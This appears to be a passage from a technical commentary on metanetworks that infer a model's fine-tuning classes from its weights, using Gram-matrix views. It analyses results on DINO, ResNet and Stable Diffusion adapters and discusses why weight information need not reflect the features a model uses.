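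DINO is also the exception to the benefit of subtraction. Subtracting the pretrained Gram matrices made both Gram views worse, even though subtracting the pretrained weights improved W U. This is possibly because fine-tuning moved all the DINO models in a common direction, which remains after we subtract the starting point. The average DINO model was 4.0% away from its pretrained weights, compared with 1.6% to 2.1% for the other trees. But subtracting the average model, which removes this common movement, didn't help the four-view metanetwork on DINO either, and only subtracting the learned reference did.

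### Why the Gram views might help

Adding third-order views, such as W W^T W, improved on an equally large control only for ResNet (93.7% against 92.4%). On DINO, it did worse (77.2% against 78.6%). Shin and colleagues prove that higher-order products can separate matrices that none of the lower-order views can separate, so adding them should have helped further if the Gram views helped because they can separate more matrices.

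They conclude that the Gram matrices are useful because their changes record the features learned during fine-tuning, as the first-order formula for a gradient step suggests. The experiment supports the negative part of this argument better than the positive part. Higher-order products also exaggerate the largest singular values of W, which could hide small but informative differences between models.

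We can see what the Gram views contain by writing the change in the weights as D = W − W0:

W^T W − W0^T W0 = W0^T D + D^T W0 + D^T D

If the weight change D is small, the first two terms dominate, and the view consists mostly of D multiplied by the fixed pretrained weights W0. This product might be easy for the metanetwork to use for reasons unrelated to features. Replacing W0 in this formula with a random matrix of the same size would test whether the pretrained weights matter.

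The largest gain from Gram views occurs where the feature-learning argument doesn't apply. Model Jungle includes adapters for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Fine-tuning adds each adapter, a product B A of two small matrices, to the frozen pretrained weights. Model Jungle's creators trained each adapter on images of one class, and the metanetwork has to identify that class. In the version with 1,000 classes and only five adapters per class, MVProbe reached 98.0% on classes it had seen in training, while ProbeX with 512 probes reached 32.2%. Heo and colleagues found that, at one layer where ProbeX failed, W U and W^T U together reached 9.8%, compared with 89.4% for all four views.

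In these experiments the metanetwork receives only B A, so the input-side Gram matrix is D^T D. This is the small term in the formula above, not the first-order change that is supposed to track features.

Heo and colleagues measured how well each of the two Gram matrices separates pairs of adapters for the same class from pairs for different classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the same layer, the output-side matrix scored 0.995 and the input-side matrix scored 0.507.

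The usual initialization of such adapters may explain this. B starts at zero and A at random, so if each adapter has its own A and training changes it little, the input directions of B A are largely random, while the output directions come from training. W W^T may therefore be useful because it keeps the output directions and removes much of the randomness from A, whereas W^T W keeps the random input directions. This explanation fits the pattern but is untested.

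### Training classes and the features a model uses

If a metanetwork can identify a model's training classes from its weights, the weights contain information about those classes, but the model may not use this information in the form that the metanetwork finds.

Researchers who train classifiers on activations face the same problem, because activations can contain information that later layers never use (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows this in vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, a classifier could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations no longer affected the model's answer. In middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though a classifier could recover little about the count.

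The risk is greater with a more powerful classifier. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) quotes a warning that a complex probe may infer features the network doesn't use. The metanetworks for the transformer trees have about 34 million parameters, while the layer they read has 0.59 million weights.

Weights can also contain information about training data even when a model has learned no useful features. Each gradient step adds products of the form (grad_z L) h^T, so a model trained on many pictures of whales accumulates weight changes along the activations those pictures produce, even if training is lazy or the labels are random. This could be tested by fine-tuning models on the same images with shuffled labels. If a metanetwork could still identify the classes, its accuracy would depend more on which images the models were trained on than on what they learned to recognise.

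Even a perfect prediction of the training classes would not show which features the network uses. In the earlier example of a lipstick detector that relied on the eyes, a metanetwork might correctly predict that the network was trained to detect lipstick, but this would not help us find the mistake.

The pretrained starting point affects how easily a metanetwork can recover the training classes. SupViT, MAE and DINO have the same architecture and the same kind of fine-tuning task, yet R-DSProbe's accuracy ranges from 79.1% to 96.5% across the three. A low score therefore does not mean that a model has learned little.

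These methods also need more than the weights of the model being examined. For each transformer tree, the metanetwork learned from roughly 700 related models with known training classes. Without such models, it would have no examples from which to learn how changes in the Gram matrix relate to training classes.
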